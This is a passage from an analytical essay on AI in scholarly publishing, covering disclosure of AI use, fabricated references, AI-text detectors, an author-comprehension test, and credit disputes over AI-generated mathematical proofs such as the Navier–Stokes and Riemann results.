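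Published papers can also lack complete records of AI use. *Work Engagement, Burnout, and Self-Care Index Scores*, a study of nursing staff in Greek hospitals, states that its authors used ChatGPT over an extended period, kept no complete log and cannot reliably name a single version. Admitting this is more useful than guessing the version. De Gruyter Brill advises authors to start documenting their tools early in a project, and *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a framework for doing so throughout research and publication.

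Xexéo would replace the single yes-or-no declaration with a set of labels. The basic version grades a text on form, generation and evaluation, and a longer version adds intent, control and traceability (whether prompts, logs, model versions and earlier drafts are available). Authors could label a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. Keeping the dimensions separate matters because a single scale from "human" to "AI" would rank an unchecked passage lightly edited by AI as safer than a carefully checked passage generated entirely by AI.

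Structured forms may make disclosure easier. Xexéo describes DAISY, a form-based tool whose evaluation with authors suggested that structure can make statements more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. Labelling AI use in every paragraph seems excessive for most papers, since several rounds of revision can mix human and machine wording until nobody can separate them. Labelling each section, with more detail for the analysis, would give reviewers most of the benefit.

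### A statement for the joint paper

Many declarations follow a template. *CEUR-WS Policy on AI-Assisting Tools* (Salatino, Fornari and Zdravkovic, 2024) supplies one for computer science workshop papers. It ends with the authors confirming that they reviewed and edited the content as needed and take full responsibility. *AI Best Practices*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), offers sample statements for different activities. Templates save time, but authors can paste in the confirmation without having reviewed anything.

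A statement for the joint paper could read as follows:

> We chose the research question and collected the data ourselves. In November 2026 we used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) to design the statistical analysis, write the code and draft all sections of the manuscript. We ran all four analyses the model proposed and report the second as our main result because it makes the weakest assumptions about missing data. The other three are in the supplement. One author, named in the contribution statement, recalculated the main estimates with code written independently of the model. We checked every reference against the original publication and rewrote the discussion. The supplement includes the analysis prompts, but we did not keep the drafting prompts. We take full responsibility for the paper.

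The opening sentences state that the AI devised the analysis, so readers will not credit the researchers with it. Reporting the number of analyses lets a reviewer judge whether the authors picked a flattering one. The statement also describes how someone checked the main result, so a reviewer can question that check, and lists what the authors did not keep. *Gut Failure as a Potential Unmeasured Modifier of Micronutrient Response*, a 2026 review article, includes a real statement of similar detail. It lists which model did which task and specifies that the authors did not use AI to search the literature, select studies or appraise evidence.

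An Elsevier journal would require the authors to split the sample statement, reporting the analysis in the methods section and the drafting in a separate declaration. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, also wants any AI that generated, processed or analysed data to be reported in the methods section, alongside other instruments, where a reviewer would look for it.

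### How often authors disclose

No survey can count AI-assisted papers directly, so researchers estimate the number from the papers' wording. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They looked for words that appeared more often in 2024 than earlier years predicted, many of them stylistic, such as "delves". From the size of this excess, they estimated that authors had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts with an LLM, and about 40% in some groups of papers.

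This estimate is a lower bound, because an LLM-assisted abstract may contain none of the telltale words. The method cannot identify which individual papers involved AI, or show whether the AI did more than polish the prose. The estimate is also two years out of date, and the true share is probably much higher now.

Authors disclose AI use much less often. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog summary of two research letters, gives disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% for manuscripts submitted to medical journals. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA*, a reply to a reader, JAMA's editors report that disclosure in their network rose over time to as much as 6%, and suggest that authors may disagree about which uses they should disclose. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a lower rate in published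 papers, with statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%).

The largest study of disclosure, *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, PNAS, 2026), searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. It also compared more than 5,000 journals, about 70% of which had adopted AI policies, and found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

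That comparison is weaker evidence of failure than the title suggests. Most of the policies permit AI use if it is disclosed, so growth in AI writing does not violate them. The 0.1% figure is stronger evidence of failure, but it does not measure how many authors broke the rules. Some of the undisclosed use was probably grammar correction, which many journals exempt, and some authors may have disclosed their use at submission in statements that were not published. In the JAMA Network, 68% of disclosures concerned correcting or refining language, so authors who disclosed were mostly reporting the least consequential kind of use. Even so, exemptions and unpublished statements seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.1% and Kobak and colleagues' minimum of 13.5%.

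### The cost of disclosing

Authors may not declare their use of AI because they expect disclosure to count against them. Matsubara describes the fear that reviewers will score a polished manuscript lower if it includes a disclosure. RheumNow also mentions authors who avoid disclosure because they fear biased editorial review.

Experiments suggest that the fear of being penalized for disclosing AI use is reasonable. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors, analysts and designers. Participants trusted people who disclosed using AI less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 2,000 people the same human-written news article, but varied the statement about AI and the race and gender of the supposed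 author. Readers rated the article lower when the statement mentioned AI help, and so did LLMs acting as raters.

Neither team tested reviewers on real manuscripts. Specialists who can assess the evidence may care more or less about who drafted the text, so the size of the penalty at a journal is uncertain. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Authors therefore have a selfish reason to disclose if exposure is likely, but to stay silent if they expect nobody to find out.

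Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that the Journal of Clinical Investigation and its sister journal now require an AI disclosure statement in every published manuscript. The editors write that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. If every paper carries a statement, having one no longer singles anyone out. An author who wants to conceal AI use must write something false, which is a bigger step than leaving a section out.

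The editors' promise does not bind reviewers or readers. As a partial remedy, the editor could withhold declarations about language help until the reviewers have submitted their scores, but pass on anything about the analysis at once. Reviewers need to know how AI was used in the analysis to do their job, whereas knowing about language help mostly gives them an excuse to mark down a non-native speaker who used a chatbot as a copy-editor.

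### What an editor can do with a declaration

Leung compares AI disclosure to a declaration of conflicts of interest or funding, which helps editors and reviewers decide where to direct their attention. This is the most practical benefit of disclosure. A reviewer who knows that an AI system designed the analysis can spend more time on its assumptions and less on the introduction. The statement also puts the authors on record, so a journal can hold them to it if it later proves false. Under ICMJE's rules, failure to disclose can lead to corrective action and, in some circumstances, a finding of misconduct.

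Declaring the use of AI does not make the work any better. Xie described a submission whose authors had openly used AI to generate the design and simulation, and it looked complete but lacked depth. Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* that most medical journals' policies concentrate on disclosure and so leave aside more fundamental questions of scholarly integrity.

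The co-editor of a veterinary journal observes in *Putting the pencil down* that editors can make authors declare their use of AI but cannot assess whether the declaration is true. Software for detecting AI-written text is too unreliable to settle the matter. The person who submitted the generated paper would risk rejection by admitting that a machine wrote it and nobody checked it, so they are more likely to declare that they used AI to improve the language. A fluent manuscript won't show that this is false, but the author's answers to questions about the work might.

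## Checking that named authors can answer for their work

Editors have little evidence for judging whether authors can answer for their work. Yan and colleagues report that Paul Albert, one of the journal editors on the August 2026 panel, had noticed more submissions whose parts did not fit together but could not tell whether AI was the cause. An editor with doubts can check the reference list, run the text through a detector, ask to see earlier drafts or question the authors, but only questioning tests whether the authors understand the work they signed.

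### Fabricated references

A language model can produce a reference that looks right in every detail but doesn't lead to a real publication. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation to his own work whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Nature (2026) reports that the citation listed the work as published in Nature, although he had never formally published it, and that the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, did not lead to the preprint.

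Automated searches for each cited work, like the one at the Agents4Science conference, also flag real publications with a misspelt title or a wrong year, so a person has to check the flagged entries. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspect references and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. One of the 30 cited a real paper at the right conference but credited it to prominent scholars who had not written it. The standard of proof was strict, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated. Even so, a journal that acted on the flags alone would probably accuse many authors of fabrication when they had only made typing errors.

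Software also misses fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references, all in four papers. An earlier automated pass had extracted no citations from three of those four.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. The share of papers citing a publication that does not exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) puts the audit's total at 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. It also cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that 146,932 such citations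 may have appeared in 2025 across four collections of papers.

The Lancet count is probably too low. Topaz's team could verify only 97.1 million of 125.6 million references, and invented references seem more likely than real ones to be among the rest. But the team also used AI to separate fabrications from formatting errors, a method it had validated on 500 records. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about this method.

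AI conferences have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined everything that three leading language-technology conferences published in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one fabricated reference, and half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the sample.

A confirmed fabrication proves that no author looked up that source in the form they cited it. This is hard to explain away and bears directly on accountability, but it does not prove that a machine wrote the rest of the paper. A clean reference list proves even less, since anyone can run the same software before submitting. Mohammad Hosseini, who co-wrote the narrower disclosure rule with David Resnik, told Retraction Watch that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Nobody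 has a good way to find such citations.

### Penalties for unchecked output

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, announced a one-year ban in May 2026 for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich set out the rule in a post that 404 Media quoted. It requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a hallucinated reference, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. Moderators must verify the evidence before imposing a ban, and authors can appeal, as TechSpot reports. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors will afterwards have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before the restrictions end.

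arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they consented to being listed. This is stricter than the local reading of accountability that Levy and others prefer, because a statistician can lose a year's access over a reference that a colleague pasted into the introduction. For teams of thousands, arXiv gives way. It would leave the collaboration to identify and punish whoever posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv might still suspend that person.

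Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. The ban also catches only careless authors, because someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks that every reference exists will leave no incontrovertible evidence, however little they understand the paper.

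Large machine learning and computer vision conferences enforce their rules on AI use mainly by rejecting papers. Payan and colleagues list NeurIPS and CVPR among the venues that can reject a paper, or act after its publication, if it contains undisclosed or unverified AI output.

Journals can also retract a paper, which means publicly notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* (September 2025) reports that COPE now recommends retraction for any form of misrepresentation, including "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". So few authors disclose AI use that a literal reading would put a large share of recent papers at risk. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* says that retraction requires clear evidence, which narrows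 the rule considerably. The guidelines recommend a correction for small errors that leave the conclusions intact, and an expression of concern, a published warning, where credible doubts remain unresolved.

Editors disagree about whether one fabricated reference is enough to retract a paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argued in The Lancet that journals should retract every such paper, partly because authors would then check more carefully. Resnik and Topaz would base the decision on what the reference supports. Topaz's team found one paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated, but 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, said that misconduct requires intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred.

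Bauchner and Rivara are right that an invented source damages trust in everything around it. But retraction means readers should discard the findings, and one invented citation in an introduction is poor evidence that the findings are wrong. In that case, a correction with a compulsory check of the remaining references would be better. Either response would be a change from current practice, since publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in the Lancet audit by February.

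Publishers can avoid some of these disputes by screening papers before review. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, screens references at submission, but people still have to verify the results, according to ALPSP, a trade association for scholarly publishers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers back to their authors when references look suspect, and usually rejects papers with more than a small proportion of such references.

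### Software that detects AI-written text

The most detailed recent account of AI-text detectors in use comes from the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments rather than experiments. Its rules required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes.

The organisers used a commercial detector called Pangram. By default it divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%. The organisers cited audits in which the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human-written texts. They also ran it on 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%.

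That control test is reassuring but small. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human papers would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 159. The organisers then shortened the windows to about 100 words, so that a few AI-written sentences could not affect the score of a long passage. This made the detector less likely to label text as AI-written. In a test on ten papers written by ChatGPT, all ten scored 90% or more with the longer windows, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

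Using the shorter windows, the organisers desk-rejected 178 submissions, normally without appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and showed other suspicious signs, such as an author with several solo submissions. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing.

A further 123 submissions scored between 80% and 90% with no other evidence against them, and their authors could appeal by supplying a version history. They had to identify a draft from before the AI editing, one from just after it, and the final paper, and show that the AI had added no new substance. A version history is better evidence than style because it shows where the ideas came from. But someone determined to cheat could fake one, and honest authors may not have kept their drafts.

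The number of honest authors a detector flags depends on its error rate and on how common generated papers are. In an illustration with invented shares, a conference receives 10,000 submissions, some generated and the rest written by people. The detector catches 70% of the generated papers, as in the test with shorter windows.

| Generated papers among 10,000 | False-positive rate | Generated papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Honest share of flagged papers |
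|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 0.1% | 700 | 9 | 1% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 1% | 700 | 90 | 11% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 2% | 700 | 180 | 20% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.1% | 140 | 10 | 7% |
| 200 (2%) | 1% | 140 | 98 | 41% |
| 200 (2%) | 2% | 140 | 196 | 58% |

A flag is strong evidence that a paper was generated if the false-positive rate is the one the audits report. If the rate is 1% and few papers in the pool are generated, about four in ten flagged papers are honest, and rejecting every flagged paper without appeal would be hard to defend.

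An average error rate can also hide the fact that a detector wrongly flags some groups more often than others. Payan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues whose title states its finding, *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*. Detectors of that period often treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, which counted against people with a smaller English vocabulary. Newer detectors may no longer have this bias, but NeurIPS published no separate error rate for authors writing in a second language. Suppose that half the 9,000 honest authors in the table's second row write in a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 1.9% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. The average is still 1%, but about 85 of the 90 people wrongly flagged are second-language writers.

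Even a perfect detector would show only who or what produced the wording. An author may have checked every line of an AI draft, or typed out by hand an analysis they do not understand. Detectors also have a short useful life, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, because AI tools change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

### Examining the authors

greCAPTCHA, the examination for authors that Payan and colleagues tested in a study published in September 2026, is meant to measure the capacity to verify, which they define as the knowledge and reasoning someone needs to assess critically the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions. The author uploads the manuscript and a statement of what they contributed. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol in the prototype, writes questions and a marking scheme to match. The author answers under supervision, and the software marks the answers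 and compiles a report for the editor.

The prototype asked eight questions, two of each of four types. Planted-error questions were multiple choice and asked which version of a claim the manuscript made. Unstated-rationale questions asked why a design choice was appropriate when the paper did not explain it. Background-knowledge questions asked for an explanation of a concept the paper took for granted, such as a statistical test, and why it mattered there. Failure-mode questions asked for a realistic condition under which the method or finding would break down, and why.

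Payan and colleagues recruited 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, mostly PhD students in computing and cognitive science. Each took one test on a paper they had helped to write and one on an unfamiliar paper, which they had received the day before. They had 15 minutes for each test, and nobody told them the tests' purpose beforehand. The unfamiliar paper came from their own field for about half of them and from a distant field for the rest.

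Participants scored an average of 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen own-paper test would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper test about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The multiple-choice questions barely distinguished the two kinds of test (AUC 0.595) because participants could search the manuscript for the answers. Excluding them raised the overall AUC to 0.934.

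The two sets of scores still overlapped. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so about one real author in five would look like a non-author. They note that expert reviewers disagree about the relative ranking of papers between a quarter and a third of the time. That comparison is not very comforting, because reviewers who disagree about a ranking are not accusing anyone of failing to understand their own work. If the conference in the illustration examined all 9,000 honest authors, it would wrongly fail about 1,800.

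Most participants liked the idea. In interviews afterwards, 23 described strongly positive experiences, and 22 made comments suggesting that the test would increase their trust in a conference or journal. They were much less happy with the marking. Twenty-three were unsure how much detail the software expected, 21 found questions unclear, and 16 disagreed with some of their marks, while only eight expressed agreement. One participant, who scored 22.9 on their own paper, protested that the marking scheme rejected their account of something they had devised. Others objected to the time pressure, to questions about trivial details, and to a format that rewards fast reading and typing in English.

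Some low scores appear to have been deserved. One participant, who scored zero on the background questions about their own paper, acknowledged not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with. Another said that researchers in their field follow standard statistical practice without always knowing why. Three participants could not answer questions about a co-author's part of the work, a problem that consortia face on a larger scale. Payan and colleagues suggest letting authors opt out of a limited number of such questions. They also recommend dropping the multiple-choice questions, stating the expected level of detail, accepting correct answers that are not in the marking scheme, and letting authors contest the result.

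The study is weaker evidence about dishonest authors than its AUC suggests. Its non-authors had a day's notice of an unfamiliar paper and no reason to study it. A person who submits a generated paper has chosen the topic, may have weeks to prepare and can rehearse likely questions with a chatbot. One participant did ask an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored only 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another, who prepared for five minutes and recognised the subject as close to their own research, scored 50.6, compared with 53.1 on their own paper. Payan and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for participants reading within their field, but with groups of about 15 the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

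A pass shows that someone could check the work, but not that they did or that the result is true. A researcher who invented the data may understand the paper better than anyone, and many honest researchers fully understand results that turn out to be wrong. Evidence about whether a result is true can come from raw data, code, independent replication or, for a proof, formal verification. Passing does not prove authorship either, because a good reader can explain a paper without having contributed to it. Payan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against treating a low score by itself as proof that an author broke the rules.

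Accountability, though, depends more on whether authors understand the work than on who did it. The prototype is not accurate enough for automatic rejection, but an editor could reasonably ask a few questions about unstated rationale and failure modes in a short call after another check has raised a doubt. In the table's second row, editors would then examine 790 papers rather than 10,000. If the test wrongly failed 20% of the 90 honest authors, 18 would remain under suspicion. The number could be higher, because second-language writers whom the detector misjudges may also struggle with a timed test in English. Letting authors ask during the call what a question means would reduce that risk.

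### The edited, joint and generated papers

Researchers who used an AI tool only to edit their paper's language should pass every check, apart from occasional false alarms. They did the study, so they can explain it, and their earlier drafts would show that the tool changed only the language.

A detector would probably flag the joint paper, correctly, because an AI system drafted the text. But at a journal that allows AI drafting, the flag only repeats what the authors have already declared. It is more useful to ask the researchers about the analysis. They should be able to explain why they reported the second of the model's four analyses and what would make it fail. If only one of them can, the contribution statement should name that person as responsible for the analysis. If none can, they have not met the condition for authorship.

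The generated paper might fail a reference check, and a detector would probably flag it. The person who submitted it unread would do badly under questioning. But suppose they study the paper for a month, check the references, rerun the analysis and then answer the questions well. They can now answer for the work, which is more than some honorary authors can do. They still did not think of the question, choose the method or write the text, and a test of understanding does not show how much credit they deserve.

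## Crediting results found mainly by an AI system

In most sciences, deciding who deserves credit for an idea can wait, because it may take years to find out whether the idea was right. But mathematicians can now have a computer check a proof within days, so when AI systems began solving famous problems in 2026, arguments about credit started almost at once.

Several parties have a claim to credit. Earlier mathematicians supplied ideas that the system extended or combined. Someone directed the system by choosing the problem, suggesting approaches and identifying which attempts were making progress. A company built the model and paid for the computing, and the system produced the argument. Under ICMJE's criteria, neither the system nor a company that only provided funding can be an author. The people directing the system often work for the company that built it, which makes it hard to separate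 their contributions from the company's.

### What a formal proof settles

Formal verification means checking every step of a proof by computer. The proofs discussed here use Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are written as code. A person or an AI system writes a precise statement of the theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. The outcome does not depend on who wrote the code or how elegant it is.

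Readers therefore don't have to trust an author that the steps are right, which removes one reason for wanting a human author. But as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, people still have to check that the Lean statement is equivalent to the theorem mathematicians set out to prove. If a definition is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove a different theorem.

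A formal proof is no evidence that a theorem is new, because Lean's kernel would also accept one published in 1950. Lean code records which theorems it uses from the shared library, but this record can't replace a reference list. Most of those theorems are standard facts, and a paper that suggested the whole strategy appears in the code only if somebody adds its title.

Verification also does not mean that anyone understands the proof. By 22 August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had a Lean-verified proof about fluid flow. Buckmaster called the first version an LLM produced "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair planned to keep working on it before publishing.

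### Ten results and an uncited argument

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a language model it had not yet released. Each solved or advanced an open problem. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the paper was nearly 250 pages long, and OpenAI put the total computing cost at $2,000.

One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He said the company had effectively plagiarised the research and that the pattern "points to research misconduct".

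Another result concerns groups, the sets with a multiplication-like operation that mathematicians use to study symmetry. It shows that at least one group is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

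In this second case, Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the sources in the paper and blamed the publicity. According to the original press release, which OpenAI later corrected, there had been no progress on the main result of the ten problems for at least a decade. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. Miller's complaint, however, was about attribution, not correctness.

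The charge of misconduct is difficult to assess because the difference between rediscovery and plagiarism depends largely on whether the author knew the earlier work. Mathematicians often rediscover each other's arguments, and the usual remedy is an added citation. Outsiders cannot tell whether Miller's paper was in Astra's training data, and OpenAI itself may be unable to tell whether the model drew on it. But OpenAI owed the citation either way, since the 2016 paper came first. OpenAI could also have asked a specialist whether the literature supported the claim that nobody had made progress for a decade.

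### The duty to trace sources

Two months earlier, 16 scholars had written a rule for this situation in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it when it was published in June. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, it had more than 130 signatories that day. More than 4,400 people have now signed.

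One view is that credit and responsibility belong to people and that nobody should give either to an automated system. On this view, human authors alone answer for the correctness of a result and for complete and accurate citations. Because AI tools are bad at attributing ideas, authors who use them should look for the sources that made the result possible. If they cannot find a satisfactory attribution, they should say so in the publication. Results should still appear in peer-reviewed venues, and press releases and blog posts may supplement peer-reviewed publication but not replace it.

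The advice to admit a failed search is sensible, because it tells readers that earlier sources may be missing. The duty to search is also practical. Other mathematicians spotted the missing sources in OpenAI's paper within days, so a few specialists could probably have found them before its release. But the declaration is not binding, and a company that publishes on its own website has no editor to insist that it comply.

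In *The Leiden Declaration*, the mathematician David Bachman praises the declaration's account of why attribution matters. Someone may spend years on one theorem, and nearly all the rewards, such as grants and promotion, come through recognition from others. But Bachman argues that careful citation would not preserve that credit, because mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly and not the earlier results behind them. He expects that as AI-generated proofs multiply, later authors will cite those proofs instead of the human work they build on.

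This seems right as a prediction, and the declaration contains little that would prevent it. Someone would have to write histories and surveys that credit earlier work, or award prizes for it. Bachman also suggests that we may have to accept lost credit in exchange for faster progress. That is less convincing, at least for the August results, because tracing their sources would have delayed publication by only days.

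### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

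The official problem includes a term for an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. Most experts left it out because they assumed it made no difference, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, saw that the force might help solve the problem. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers to make a new solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize.

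Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach with help from several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August 2026, after almost a year of slow progress, they found a smooth force that worked for the Euler equations. They were still rewriting the proof when rumours of it reached OpenAI.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its AI agents found a proof. On 1 September the company's researchers heard that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They assigned some groups of agents to the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in which the fluid stays smooth and others to the versions in which it breaks down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem that involved no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex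 to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, found the proof about 88 hours after the first launch. A second model translated it into Lean in another 17 hours. The computing cost several million dollars.

Buckmaster released the Euler results just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later. In a statement accompanying the results, Buckmaster said OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's unpublished drafts, all of which they had put into Codex, but stressed that this was not an accusation. Buckmaster also said that OpenAI had not answered when asked whether its model had trained on those sessions.

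OpenAI's replies became firmer over two days. It first said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the next evening the company called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

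The second reply covers the August breakthrough, but not the earlier months of the project or Alpöge's prompts. Still, there is an innocent explanation for the similar approach, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour may have mattered more than any data, because it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on these problems that week.

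Scholarly rules offer little protection to researchers in Buckmaster's position. A basic rule of peer review forbids reviewers from exploiting unpublished manuscripts, but a software supplier owes its customers only what the law and its own terms require. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* notes that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. A university could reasonably require its researchers to use business accounts for unpublished work.

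Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on its proof if the paper acknowledged the model, and that it had wanted Alpöge excluded because he worked for a competitor. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI says it offered simultaneous release, which would recognise the pair's priority. The arrangement Buckmaster described would have been honorary authorship, which breaks ICMJE's rules even with the model acknowledged, because he had taken no part in finding that proof.

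The paper's only listed author is "OPENAI". In the Belgian Mathematical Society's *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous researcher objects that this hides where the strategy came from, what the company's staff did and what the agents did. A company is a better author than a chatbot in that it can publish a correction and be sued, but a reader with a question about the proof doesn't know whom to ask.

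Outside OpenAI, people largely agreed that the proof owed an intellectual debt to earlier mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the proof follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Still, OpenAI and its agents did something that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed, and Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves". OpenAI conceded priority to Buckmaster and Alpöge on the Euler equations with an outside force.

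### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, equates that to 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

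Bachman had asked in June what mathematicians should do with a proof that nobody could read in a lifetime, using the Riemann hypothesis as the example. The Leiden Declaration does not answer this question. The proof was so long partly because of how the system had found it. Within five days there was a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At the same number of lines to the page, that is about 1,100 pages, which a determined seminar could read.

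Alpöge has a stronger claim to this proof than someone who types in a single instruction. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The collaboration resembles the one behind the joint paper, except that here the AI did the hardest part. Naming Alpöge as the author is correct under ICMJE's criteria if he can answer for the work, and readers need his description of who did what to understand what his authorship means.

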